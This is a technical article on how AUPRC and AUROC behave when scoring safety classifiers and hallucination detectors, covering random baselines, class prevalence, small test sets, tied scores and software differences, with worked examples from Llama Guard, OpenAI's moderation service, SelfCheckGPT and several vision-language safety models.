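OpenAI has since filled the gap in its categories with two new ones, "illicit" and "illicit/violent", which cover advice on how to commit wrongdoing and were announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives their AUPRCs as 0.747 and 0.725 but doesn't give class counts or baselines, so, as in 2023, readers can't tell how far the scores are from chance. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, after which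 it can no longer be tested.

### SelfCheckGPT's random row

Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT in 2023 to detect false statements by language models. The method samples several responses to the same prompt and checks whether they agree, since responses tend to be consistent about facts the model has learned and to contradict one another where it has made something up. They tested the method on 238 short biographies that GPT-3 wrote of people in WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. Annotators judged the accuracy of all 1,908 sentences.

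The paper's results table, which is in per cent, starts with a row for random scores. The methods the paper compares with its own include several that use a second model, LLaMA-30B, to measure how surprising GPT-3's text is. One of these scores a sentence by its least expected word, so a sentence with one very improbable word counts as likely to be false. The table gives this method's AUPRC for the three detection tasks.

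| Positives | Count | Random | LLaMA-30B score | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sentences, whether the error is major or minor | 1,392 of 1,908 | 72.96 | 74.01 | 1.01 |
| Sentences with major errors, leaving out wholly invented biographies | 485 of 1,632 | 29.72 | 27.14 | 0.91 |
| True sentences | 516 of 1,908 | 27.04 | 31.08 | 1.15 |

The highest of the three AUPRCs, 74.01, is only 1.05 points above random. Random scores get 72.96 because almost three quarters of the sentences contain an error. The 27.14 in the second task is below random. The lower limit on AUPRC implies that the AUROC in that task was at most about 0.52.

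Manakul, Liusie and Gales also averaged each method's scores over each biography and compared the averages with the annotators' judgements. The correlation for this LLaMA-30B score was −22.83 on a scale from −100 to 100, so biographies scored as more suspect tended to be more accurate. With 238 biographies, this is unlikely to be chance. One possible reason is that accurate biographies contain exact dates, surnames and place names, any of which may get a low probability from a model that lacks information about the person, while invented ones can consist of stock phrases.

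### Which class counts as positive

The first and third tasks use the same 1,908 sentences and scores and differ only in which class is positive, so their random baselines, 72.96 and 27.04, add up to 100. When true sentences are the positives, the scores have to be reversed so that the least surprising sentence ranks first.

AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one positive and one negative, that are correctly ordered. It doesn't change if you swap the classes and reverse the scores. After the swap, a pair is correctly ordered if the old negative outscores the old positive on the reversed scale, which happens exactly when the old positive scored higher on the original scale.

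Swapping the positive class changes AUPRC because precision becomes the share of harmless items among those with the lowest scores, rather than the share of harmful items among those with the highest. In the first section's example of three harmful and seven harmless prompts, the detector had an AUROC of 0.81 and an average precision of 0.72. With the harmless prompts as positives, the ranking is read from the bottom up, and the precisions at the seven positives are 1, 1, 1, 1, 5/6, 6/7 and 7/9, with a mean of 0.92. The AUROC is still 17/21, or 0.81, but the random baseline rises from 0.30 to 0.70 and the lift falls from 2.4 to 1.3, although the ranking is the same.

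Swapping which class counts as positive can move a detector's AUPRC from one side of the random baseline to the other. Detector A, which gave both its highest and its lowest scores to negatives, had an AUPRC of 0.090, below the baseline of 0.10. If its 900 harmless items are the positives and its scores are reversed, its AUPRC is 0.924, above the baseline of 0.90. Its AUROC is 0.5 either way. The detector's 180 lowest scores all belong to harmless items, and only the second AUPRC gives much weight to that end of the list.

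This is also why it is misleading to say that AUPRC concentrates on the positive class, as Inan and colleagues do in explaining why they use it. McDermott and colleagues call that claim unfounded, because AUPRC gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, not to either class.

Researchers who work on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike a model's training data, met this problem early because neither class is the obvious positive. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) warns that authors must therefore specify which class is positive. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) reports a single AUROC and two AUPRCs, one with familiar inputs as positives and one with unfamiliar inputs. A safety paper could also report both AUPRCs, since they can be computed from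 the same detector scores. They describe opposite ends of the ranking, so one would serve a team that wants to find harmful items and the other a team that wants to release harmless items without review.

AUROC has a random baseline of 0.5 at any prevalence, and some newer work on false statements uses it. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested four detectors on the answers that two small language models gave to trivia questions, with 200 items per model, and reports AUROCs with 95% confidence intervals. A version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.723 on one model's answers and 0.856 on the other's, both well above 0.5. A simple comparison of the words in repeated answers scored higher on both models, at 0.836 and 0.873.

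### Safety questions that rank images below chance

Weng, Li and Martin (2026) report AUROC, AUPRC and class shares together in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*. They used seven vision-language models, which take images as well as text, as safety detectors. They asked each model whether an input was unsafe (U) or safe (S), wording the question in 15 equivalent ways, and used the probability of the answer U as the score. The test sets were UnsafeBench, which has 2,037 images, 38.1% of them unsafe, and HoliSafe-Bench, which has 4,031 pairs of an image and a user's question, 43.0% of them unsafe.

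They chose one wording for each model using 8,109 separate training images from UnsafeBench. This procedure resulted in the same wording for Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B-IT, and with it both models had an AUROC below 0.5 and an AUPRC below prevalence on both test sets.

| Model | Test set | Prevalence | AUROC | AUPRC | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | UnsafeBench | 0.381 | 0.430 | 0.339 | 0.89 |
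| Qwen3-VL-8B | HoliSafe-Bench | 0.430 | 0.499 | 0.413 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | UnsafeBench | 0.381 | 0.351 | 0.311 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | HoliSafe-Bench | 0.430 | 0.326 | 0.332 | 0.77 |

Qwen3-VL-8B, in the second row, has an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5 and an AUPRC below prevalence, like the hypothetical detector A and for the same reason. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the safe inputs, it caught 2.4% of the unsafe ones, and at 10% it caught 6.3%. Random scores would catch 5% and 10%. HoliSafe-Bench has more than 1,700 unsafe inputs, so these differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance. The ROC curve must rise above the diagonal at higher false positive rates, or the AUROC would be well below 0.5.

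Gemma's AUROCs of 0.351 and 0.326 look more like a reversed ranking. Negating the scores would raise the AUROCs to 0.649 and 0.674, still below the model's medians of 0.792 and 0.725 across the 15 wordings. For Qwen3-VL-8B on HoliSafe-Bench, negation would raise the AUROC only from 0.499 to 0.501, compared with a median of 0.753. So the wording worsened both models' rankings in a way that a simple sign error doesn't explain.

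This wording was selected because the selection criterion didn't measure ranking. Weng and colleagues chose the wording with the lowest negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer). This measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A correct answer given a probability of 0.4 adds a loss of 0.9, while one given 0.001 adds 6.9. On the training images, Qwen3-VL-8B made mistakes on 58.7% of items with the chosen wording, compared with 30.8% for a typical one. But it was more than 90% confident in only 28.9% of those mistakes, compared with 70.6% of the mistakes it made with the typical wording, so the chosen wording had a lower loss despite producing more errors. The AUROC on the training images was already below 0.5, at 0.432 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.366 for Gemma, so checking it would have ruled the wording out before the test.

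These two cases stand out because they were selected, but poor rankings were common among the wordings. Of the 14 combinations of model and test set, 11 had at least one wording with an AUROC below 0.5, and 10 had at least one with an AUPRC below prevalence. On UnsafeBench, the lowest AUROC for the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B was 0.486, but all 15 of its wordings had an AUPRC of at least 0.394, above the prevalence of 0.381. At least one wording was therefore worse than random by AUROC but better than random by AUPRC, the reverse of detector C.

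## Small samples, tied scores and software

Comparing a published AUPRC with the prevalence π works for large test sets in which most items have distinct scores. In a small test set, random scores have an expected average precision well above π, and a single result can be far from its expected value. When many items share a score, the AUPRC also depends on which program computed it.

### The random baseline in a small test set

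Take a random ranking of n items, m of them positives, and pick one positive. It is equally likely to be at any rank i from 1 to n. The precision there is the number of positives in the first i places, divided by i. The chosen item counts as one of them. The i − 1 items above it come from the other n − 1 items, which include m − 1 positives, so on average they add (i−1)(m−1)/(n−1). Hence

expected precision at rank i = (1 + (i−1)(m−1)/(n−1)) / i.

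Averaging this over all n ranks gives

expected AP = (H_n + (m−1)(n−H_n)/(n−1)) / n,

where H_n is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. Resta (2012), in *On the Expected Average Precision of the Random Ranker*, already had a closed expression for this quantity. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, derive a more general one for lists cut off after k places, and setting k = n gives the formula above.

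On a test set of 100 items with 5 positives, the expected average precision of random scores is (H_100 + 4 × 94.81/99)/100 = (5.187 + 3.831)/100 = 0.090, although the prevalence is 0.05. A detector with an average precision of 0.07 on this test set is therefore above the prevalence but below the average for random scores.

The excess comes from the top of the ranking. A positive at rank 1 has a precision of 1 and one at rank 2 has at least 0.5, whatever the prevalence. Subtracting π from the formula shows how large the excess is:

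expected AP − π = (1−π)(H_n − 1)/(n − 1)

In a small sample, a random ranking's expected average precision exceeds the prevalence π. The excess shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size. When positives are rare, the excess as a fraction of π is roughly (H_n − 1)/m, where m is the number of positives and H_n is the nth harmonic number. The number of positives therefore matters most for reports of lift, which is average precision divided by π.

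| Items | Positives | Prevalence | Expected AP of a random ranking | Divided by prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.593 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.090 | 1.80 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.512 | 1.02 |
| 600 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 1.99 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 1.09 |

The first row is an example from Bestgen (2015). *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* lists all ten possible rankings and averages their scores. For larger collections, it gives a procedure that adds up the probability of each positive landing at each rank. Bestgen found that the exact baseline was within 0.01 of the prevalence from 600 items upwards, and calls prevalence an excellent approximation at those sizes. That is true of the absolute gap, but the relative gap can still be large. The fourth row has 600 items, and its random baseline is twice the prevalence.

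The 200-item and 10,000-item rows match the values in the November 2026 guide by Baygin and colleagues, who checked them by computing average precision on 20,000 random orderings of the smaller set and 2,000 of the larger.

### How far random scores stray from the baseline

Manzhos and colleagues also derive the variance of average precision under random rankings. For 100 items, 5 of them positive, the standard deviation is 0.062, more than two thirds of the expected value of 0.090. The distribution has a long upper tail. One random ranking in twenty has a positive in first place, which guarantees an average precision of at least 0.2, four times the prevalence.

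In large test sets, the standard deviation of a random detector's average precision approaches √(π(1−π)/n), but a test on AUPRC alone can still miss a fault that is obvious from the top of the ranking. Detector A, which gave its 180 highest and 180 lowest scores to negatives, had an AUPRC of 0.090 on 1,000 items with 100 positives. Random scores on that test set have an expected average precision of 0.106 and a standard deviation of 0.011, so detector A is only about 1.4 standard deviations below the expected value, too little to rule out chance. Yet a random detector would almost never rank 180 negatives above the first positive. With ten times as many items of the same kind, the gap in AUPRC would be more than three standard deviations.

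To measure how much scores vary by chance, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, varied the ratio of positives to negatives from 99:1 to 1:99 and scored 100 sets of random predictions at each ratio. The mean AUROC stayed near 0.5, but among the runs above the mean, the average excess reached about 0.25, so a lucky run could show an AUROC of about 0.75. For AUPRC, the upward deviations reached about 0.10.

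When a test set has a single positive, that item's rank alone determines the AUROC. A random detector's AUROC is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the runs above 0.5 should average 0.75, an excess of 0.25 over the baseline. Random AUROCs vary this widely because the smaller class has so few items. With 100 positives and 900 negatives, their standard deviation is only 0.03.

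Hermary and colleagues treat AUPRC's smaller spread as an advantage and call the metric stable. This comparison makes AUPRC look better than it should when positives are rare, because its baseline is also small. With 5 positives among 100 items, a random detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.13, about a quarter of its expected value of 0.5. The standard deviation of its average precision is 0.062, which is smaller in absolute terms but much larger relative to the baseline for that metric.

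Random predictions have a high expected AUPRC when most examples are positive. Researchers often test anomaly detectors on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by treating one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies, which gives a random baseline of 0.90.

### Shuffling labels and resampling items

Label shuffling tests whether a shortfall below the random baseline could be due to chance. The evaluator keeps the detector's scores, randomly reassigns the labels with the same number of positives, and recomputes the average precision. Repeating this several thousand times gives the null distribution, the range of results to expect when the scores are unrelated to the labels. The p-value for the shortfall is the share of shuffles whose average precision is at or below the real result.

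Bestgen's five-document test set has only ten possible rankings, so the whole null distribution can be listed. The average precisions are 1.00, 0.83, 0.75, 0.70, 0.58, 0.50, 0.45, 0.42, 0.37 and 0.33. A detector that scored 0.37 would be below the prevalence of 0.40, but two of the ten rankings score that low or lower, so the p-value is 0.2. Even the worst possible ranking has a p-value of 0.1, so no result on this test set could be good evidence that a detector is worse than random.

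If no scores are tied, the null distribution depends only on n and m. A reader who knows the test set's class counts could then run the test on a published value, such as OpenAI's 0.067 in the Llama Guard paper, without seeing the individual scores.

Baygin and colleagues recommend a percentile bootstrap to show how precisely the test set measures a detector's average precision, which shuffling doesn't show. The evaluator draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so some items can repeat and others can be left out. The evaluator does this several thousand times, recomputes average precision for each draw, and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval. Drawing positives and negatives separately keeps the prevalence, and so the baseline, the same in every draw. If the interval comfortably includes the finite-sample baseline, the evaluator can't distinguish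 the detector from a random one using this test. With only five positives, even the interval is unreliable, because every draw reuses the same five.

Both methods assume that the items are independent, which they often aren't in safety data. A test set may contain fifty rewordings of one jailbreak, or many sentences from one generated text. Resampling whole groups corrects for this. Baygin and colleagues show the effect on accuracy using 700 segments from 10 participants. The 95% interval was 0.829 to 0.881 when they treated the segments as independent and 0.677 to 0.916 when they resampled participants.

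In the SelfCheckGPT results, one method scored 27.14 on 1,632 sentences, compared with 29.72 for the random baseline. If the sentences were independent, that score would be about two and a half standard deviations below the random expectation. But they come from fewer than 238 biographies, and a biography with one major error is likely to contain others, so the evidence that the method does worse than random is weaker than it would be with 1,632 independent sentences.

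### Tied scores

A detector that gives every item the same score cannot rank positives above negatives. The only threshold that flags anything flags everything, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, π. Average precision multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that threshold and sums the products, so here it is 1 × π = π.

Some programs instead draw the precision-recall curve and measure the area under it with straight lines between neighbouring points. This requires a starting point at recall 0, where precision has no defined value. The documentation of scikit-learn's *precision_recall_curve*, a function in a widely used Python library, states that it adds a point there with a precision of 1. The constant detector's only other point is the one at recall 1 and precision π, and the area under the line between the two is

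(1 + π)/2.

At π = 0.10, this gives an AUPRC of 0.55, a lift of 5.5 for a detector that does not separate the classes at all. The scikit-learn documentation for *average_precision_score* warns that this straight-line method "can be too optimistic".

The same line explains an odd result from Hermary and colleagues, who find that AUPRC can reach 0.75 on a balanced test set even when the detector flags nothing. With π = 0.5, (1 + π)/2 is 0.75.

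Straight lines are correct for the ROC curve. If the evaluator breaks a tie at random, TPR and FPR rise together in a fixed proportion. Precision behaves differently, because it is a ratio whose denominator grows as the detector flags more items. Suppose a threshold flags TP positives and FP negatives, and the next group of tied items brings in k negatives for each positive. After x more positives, the expected curve has

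precision = (TP + x) / (TP + x + FP + kx),

which is usually a sagging curve, below the straight line. For the constant detector TP and FP start at zero, and the formula gives π at every recall. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2016), in *Precrec*, a paper on their own software for drawing these curves, point out that the difference matters when neighbouring points are far apart. This happens in small test sets, and also in large ones with many ties or very few positives.

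Baygin and colleagues show how much ties can matter, using 10,000 items at a prevalence of 1%. With continuous scores, average precision was 0.354, and the area under the precision-recall curve with its points joined by straight lines was 0.353. They then rounded the scores to seven distinct values, which discards information about the order. Average precision fell to 0.230, but the straight-line area rose to 0.412. Someone comparing the two versions by straight-line area would conclude that rounding had improved the detector.

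### One detector, six AUPRCs

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, compared ten programs used, by their estimate, in more than 3,000 published studies. Most of the programs agreed on AUROC. For AUPRC, the programs differed in how they joined the points on the precision-recall curve, where they started the curve and how they handled tied scores.

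One of the tests used a yes-or-no classifier of blood cells, which labelled one cluster as the target type and all other cells as something else. The ten programs gave six different AUPRCs for it, from 0.416 to 0.684. Average precision generally gave the lowest values, and joining points on the curve with straight lines gave the highest. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the thirteen teams ranked first, tenth or last, depending on the program and its settings.

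The program PerfMeas ranks tied items in the order they appear in the input file. If the file lists the positives first, as many test files do, PerfMeas ranks every positive above every negative even for a detector that gives every item the same score.

Chen and colleagues advise authors to avoid joining points on the curve with straight lines, and to name the program, its version and its method. The metric's name isn't enough, because TorchMetrics' *Average Precision* documentation describes average precision as equivalent to the area under the precision-recall curve, whereas scikit-learn's warns that the two can differ. The version matters too. Dingwall's *Stepping away from linear interpolation* describes an older version of scikit-learn that used straight lines to calculate average precision, which favoured models with few distinct scores when negatives outnumbered positives.

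Shuffling the labels also reveals this problem, provided the evaluator uses the same program for the shuffled labels as for the real result. For the constant detector at π = 0.10, a program that uses linear interpolation returns 0.55 on every shuffle.

### Detectors that answer only "safe" or "unsafe"

Many safety detectors are language models that write a verdict, usually "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict itself is used as the score, there are only two possible scores, and nearly every item ties with hundreds of others. Qwen3Guard, a detector from Alibaba, can also output "controversial", but this third label helps only a little because it adds just one threshold.

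*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) avoids most ties by computing the score from the probability the model gives its verdict. A language model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text, that could come next. If the first token of the verdict is "unsafe", the score is that token's probability. If it is "safe", the score is 1 minus that probability. An item that the model calls unsafe with probability 0.97 therefore ranks above one it calls unsafe with probability 0.60.

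TWGuard is a version of Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B that Chu and colleagues trained further on Taiwanese prompts. Their test set had 133 harmful and 532 harmless prompts. The original model flagged 75 of the harmful prompts and 14 of the harmless ones, while TWGuard flagged 125 harmful prompts and 1 harmless one. The table shows the AUPRC each way of joining the points would give if only the verdicts were available.

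| Method | Llama-Guard-3-8B | TWGuard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.562 | 0.944 | 0.382 |
| Curve for ties broken at random | 0.620 | 0.956 | 0.336 |
| Straight lines, starting at precision 1 | 0.747 | 0.972 | 0.225 |

The original model's AUPRC varies by 0.18 between methods and TWGuard's by less than 0.03, because the straight lines raise the score most for a detector that misses many positives. The apparent benefit of the extra training ranges from 0.23 to 0.38 depending on the method, even though the verdicts are identical.

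Using token probabilities, Chu and colleagues report 0.654 for the original model and 0.970 for TWGuard. They too used the straight-line rule, which does little harm when most items have different scores. It can still inflate the result if the model's probabilities are so extreme that many round to exactly 0 or 1, so it is worth counting the distinct scores.

Some commercial services return only a verdict, without a probability. The TPR and FPR at that single operating point, along with the class counts, fully describe the test results. An AUPRC computed from them adds only the software's assumption about how to join the points.

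## Llama Guard on three test sets: how prevalence moves AUPRC

A detector's AUPRC can change a great deal from one test set to another, even when the software and the handling of ties stay the same. The overall results that Inan and colleagues published for Llama Guard in 2023 are an example. In these results, a prompt counts as positive if it is harmful in any category, unlike in the per-category scores discussed earlier.

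| Detector | Llama Guard's own prompts | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's service | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective | 0.728 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's AUPRC, in the first row, is very high on prompts like those it trained on, lower on OpenAI's texts, and low on ToxicChat, which consists of real chatbot prompts. The share of positives falls in the same order, which would lower AUPRC even if the detector ranked examples equally well on all three sets. Some of the decline may also reflect weaker ranking on OpenAI's texts and ToxicChat.

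### The share of harmful items in each test set

Llama Guard's own dataset has 13,997 prompts, of which 6,769 (48.4%) are harmful. The test set is a random quarter of that dataset, so its harmful share should be close to 48.4%. Markov and colleagues released OpenAI's public moderation dataset with their 2022 paper. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists 522 of that dataset's 1,680 texts (31.1%) as harmful.

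The share of toxic prompts in ToxicChat depends on which part of the dataset a paper uses. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,166 prompts that people typed into a demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna, of which 7.1% are labelled toxic. The test half has 362 positives among 5,083 prompts, also 7.1%. To save work, the annotators skipped prompts to which Perspective gave a very low toxicity score and labelled them harmless automatically. Many papers use only the human-annotated part of the test half, which has the same 362 positives among 2,853 prompts, or 12.7%.

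Lin and colleagues' expectation that the skipped prompts have little or no effect on an evaluation holds for average precision, but not for AUROC, if the detector also ranks those prompts below every toxic prompt. Average precision stays the same because only negatives ranked above a positive lower the precision at that positive. But dropping 2,230 such low-ranked negatives multiplies every FPR by 4,721/2,491, or 1.9, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.81. It would also raise the random AUPRC baseline from 0.071 to 0.127. Inan and colleagues don't specify which part they scored, but the choice probably matters little for their AUPRC.

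The next table gives the share of positives in test sets common in papers on safety detectors. Each share is also the random baseline for AUPRC. The counts come mostly from Liu and colleagues and from *Granite Guardian* (2024), which presents IBM's family of detectors.

| Test set | Items scored | Positives | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, whole test half | prompts | 362 | 5,083 | 7.1% |
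| ToxicChat, annotated part | prompts | 362 | 2,853 | 12.7% |
| OpenAI moderation set | texts | 522 | 1,680 | 31.1% |
| WildGuardMix | prompts | 754 | 1,725 | 43.7% |
| XSTest | prompts | 200 | 450 | 44.4% |
| Aegis | prompts | 233 | 359 | 64.9% |
| HarmBench | prompts | 239 | 239 | 100% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | prompts | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| WildGuardMix | responses | 285 | 1,725 | 16.5% |
| SafeRLHF | responses | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50.0% |
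| BeaverTails | responses | 1,733 | 3,021 | 57.4% |

HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests have no negatives, so they can only measure recall. Every detector gets an AUPRC of 1 on them, and AUROC is undefined.

Prevalence can also depend on how an evaluator treats borderline items. The Aegis data labels ambiguous cases "needs caution". *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set with 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 ambiguous ones. Counting the ambiguous items as harmful gives a prevalence of 65.6%, and counting them as safe gives 53.3%. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) counts them as harmful, which it describes as conservative safety practice. Two papers could therefore use the same texts and detector and still have random AUPRC baselines 12 points apart.

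### One ROC curve at four prevalences

A detector with a fixed ROC curve shows what prevalence does by itself. Suppose that at every recall r

FPR = r⁹.

The mean of r⁹ between 0 and 1 is 1/10, so the AUROC is 0.90. Putting this FPR into the formula for precision gives

precision = πr / (πr + (1−π)r⁹) = 1 / (1 + ((1−π)/π) × r⁸),

and AUPRC is the integral of this expression from r = 0 to r = 1.

At the threshold that catches 80% of the positives, the FPR is 0.8⁹, or 0.13, on any test set. Dividing it by the recall of 0.8 gives 0.8⁸, or 0.168. At a prevalence of 48.4% there are 1.07 negatives for each positive, so precision is 1/(1 + 1.07 × 0.168) = 0.85. At 7.1% there are 13 negatives for each positive, so precision is 1/(1 + 13 × 0.168) = 0.31. Precision also falls with prevalence at every other threshold, by differing amounts.

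| Test set with this prevalence | Prevalence | AUPRC of the fixed curve | Llama Guard's reported AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard's own prompts | 48.4% | 0.921 | 0.945 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 31.1% | 0.875 | 0.847 |
| ToxicChat, whole test half | 7.1% | 0.734 | 0.626 |
| None of the three | 2.0% | 0.628 | |

Between the first row and the third, AUPRC falls by 0.187 for the fixed ROC curve and by 0.319 for Llama Guard. Prevalence could therefore account for more than half of Llama Guard's drop, if its ROC curve resembles the fixed one. The fixed curve's AUPRC only falls to Llama Guard's 0.626 when prevalence is about 2%.

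### How much of the drop prevalence could produce

The size of the effect depends on the shape of the ROC curve, which Inan and colleagues don't publish. But there is a limit that holds for every shape. Suppose a threshold has precision p on one test set, and a second test set has k times as many negatives per positive. If TPR and FPR stay the same, precision on the second set is

p / (p + k(1−p)).

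For k above 1, this function is convex: its graph bends upwards. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, then says that the mean of the new precisions is at least what the formula gives for the mean of the old ones. If A is the AUPRC on the first test set, it follows that

AUPRC on the second set ≥ A / (A + k(1−A)).

OpenAI's moderation set has 2.08 times as many negatives per positive as Llama Guard's own prompts. With A = 0.945, this difference in prevalence alone could lower AUPRC no further than 0.892. Llama Guard's reported AUPRC was 0.847, and the gap of 0.045 is rather large to be sampling noise, given 522 positives. Llama Guard must therefore have ranked OpenAI's texts less well than its own prompts.

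For ToxicChat, k is 12.2 and the limit is 0.585, below the reported 0.626. The change in prevalence alone could therefore have produced the whole drop, but it didn't have to, because the size of its effect depends on how the detector ranks examples. A detector that mixes all its positives evenly with the top 5.5% of the negatives has an AUPRC of 0.945 on the first test set and 0.585 at ToxicChat's prevalence. A detector with FPR = r¹³ at recall r also starts at 0.945 but falls only to 0.810. The first detector falls further even though its AUROC is higher, at 0.973 against 0.929.

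Llama Guard's three AUPRCs show that something besides prevalence changed between the first two test sets, but they don't show how much of the drop on ToxicChat is due to prevalence.

### Differences in policy, labels and text

The test sets also differ in their sources and labelling policies. Llama Guard's prompts came from Anthropic's data, and Meta labelled them under its own policy. OpenAI's set contains text from web pages and language models, labelled for eight categories of undesired content. ToxicChat's labels follow definitions of offensive language, but also cover jailbreaks with little or no offensive wording. Inan and colleagues warn that comparisons across datasets are hard because each test set follows its own list of harms. Their warning is sound but leaves out prevalence, which would complicate comparisons even if all three datasets followed one policy.

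The other two detectors' scores show that differences in policy and text can outweigh the effect of prevalence. OpenAI's service had an AUPRC of 0.764 on Llama Guard's prompts and 0.856 on OpenAI's own set, where positives are scarcer. Perspective's AUPRC also rose, from 0.728 to 0.787. If the ROC curve stays the same, lower prevalence can only lower AUPRC, so both services must have ranked the items in OpenAI's set better. This is to be expected for OpenAI's service, which was built to detect the categories used in that set.

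*Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet et al., 2024) tested Llama Guard again and reported both its AUPRC and its TPR at fixed FPRs. TPR at a fixed FPR doesn't depend on prevalence.

| Test set | Prevalence | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation set | 31.1% | 0.759 | 0.349 | 0.847 |
| ToxicChat, whole test half | 7.1% | 0.909 | 0.497 | 0.701 |

Llama Guard caught more of the positives on ToxicChat at both FPRs, but its AUPRC was 0.146 lower there because its precision was lower. At an FPR of 10%, precision is 0.77 on OpenAI's set and 0.41 on ToxicChat, which has almost six times as many negatives per positive. At an FPR of 0.1%, Llama Guard has a higher TPR on OpenAI's set (0.146) than on ToxicChat (0.053), but this comparison is very noisy because that threshold flags only about one of OpenAI's 1,158 negatives. Most of the difference between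 the two AUPRCs in this run looks like an effect of prevalence, since Llama Guard does not handle ToxicChat worse over most of the useful range.

The same paper also reports a difference in AUPRC that prevalence does little to explain. OpenAI's service had an AUPRC of 0.976 on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 25.6% of them toxic, and 0.631 on ToxicChat. Hu and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous prompts in ToxicChat. The service scored only 14.9% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts above 0.5, compared with 71.5% of those in the other set. The limit derived above supports their explanation, since prevalence alone could not have lowered the AUPRC from 0.976 to below about 0.90. The service's TPR at 1% FPR also fell, from 0.816 to 0.390.

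If the raw score and label of each item were published, anyone could recompute AUPRC at a common prevalence, as Abbasi and colleagues did for detectors of hijacked agents, and see how much of a drop is due to prevalence. Reporting AUROC beside each AUPRC would give part of the answer. Equal AUROCs on all three test sets would mean that Llama Guard separated the classes equally well overall. A lower AUROC on one of them would mean that its items were harder for Llama Guard to rank. Finding out whether the policy, the labels or the text made them harder would take further work, such as labelling the same texts again under a second policy.

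### Three scores for one detector on ToxicChat

A second obstacle is that the 0.626 is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues reran Llama Guard on ToxicChat and got 0.664, and Hu and colleagues got 0.701. On OpenAI's moderation set, the three papers report almost identical scores of 0.847, 0.845 and 0.847.

One difference is the description of harms in Llama Guard's input. Inan and colleagues supplied ToxicChat's own definitions, while the other two papers used Llama Guard's default list. In Inan and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's set, fitting the description to the test set raised AUPRC from 0.837 with the default list to 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and to 0.872 after adding a few examples of each. On ToxicChat, however, they reported the lowest of the three scores even though they used the fitted description.

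The data may also have differed. OpenAI's set is a single list of 1,680 texts, whereas ToxicChat exists in more than one version and has separate labels for toxicity and jailbreaks. Most later papers use version 0124, apparently named for January 2024, a month after the Llama Guard paper came out. OpenAI's service also scored higher in Hu and colleagues' run than in the original one (0.631 against 0.588). A change in the data could explain this, though OpenAI may have updated the service in between.

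Whatever the cause, repeating nominally the same test changed AUPRC by up to 0.075, nearly twice the 0.038 difference between Llama Guard and OpenAI's service in the original ToxicChat column.

### Comparing detectors within one column

Detectors in the same column of a results table are scored on the same items with the same labels, so they have the same random baseline and the same mix of easy and hard items. Llama Guard's AUPRC of 0.626 on ToxicChat can therefore be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.588 and Perspective's 0.532, but not with Llama Guard's 0.945 on a different test set.

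This holds only if every number in the column comes from the same data. Ghosh and colleagues ran Llama Guard themselves but copied the ToxicChat scores for OpenAI's service and Perspective from the Llama Guard paper. Their ToxicChat column lists 0.664 for Llama Guard and 0.588 for OpenAI's service, a gap twice as wide as in the Llama Guard paper. If the two runs used different versions of ToxicChat, part of that gap is due to the data rather than the detectors.

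Ghosh and colleagues also write that OpenAI's service does better on its own test set but "struggles" with ToxicChat. It does score below Llama Guard on ToxicChat. But the drop in its AUPRC from 0.856 to 0.588 is weak evidence that it handles ToxicChat worse than its own test set, because the difference in prevalence alone could take a detector with an unchanged ROC curve from 0.856 to as low as 0.503.

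Small differences within a column still need a confidence interval. On OpenAI's moderation set, Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.009 lower than that of OpenAI's service. With 522 positives, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

The order of the detectors within a column may also change at a different prevalence. In Hu and colleagues' run on OpenAI's set, OpenAI's service caught more positives than Llama Guard at 10% FPR (0.824 against 0.759) but fewer at 1% FPR (0.320 against 0.349), so their ROC curves cross. Low FPRs matter more to AUPRC when positives are scarcer, so Llama Guard could then overtake the service on AUPRC even if both ROC curves stayed the same.

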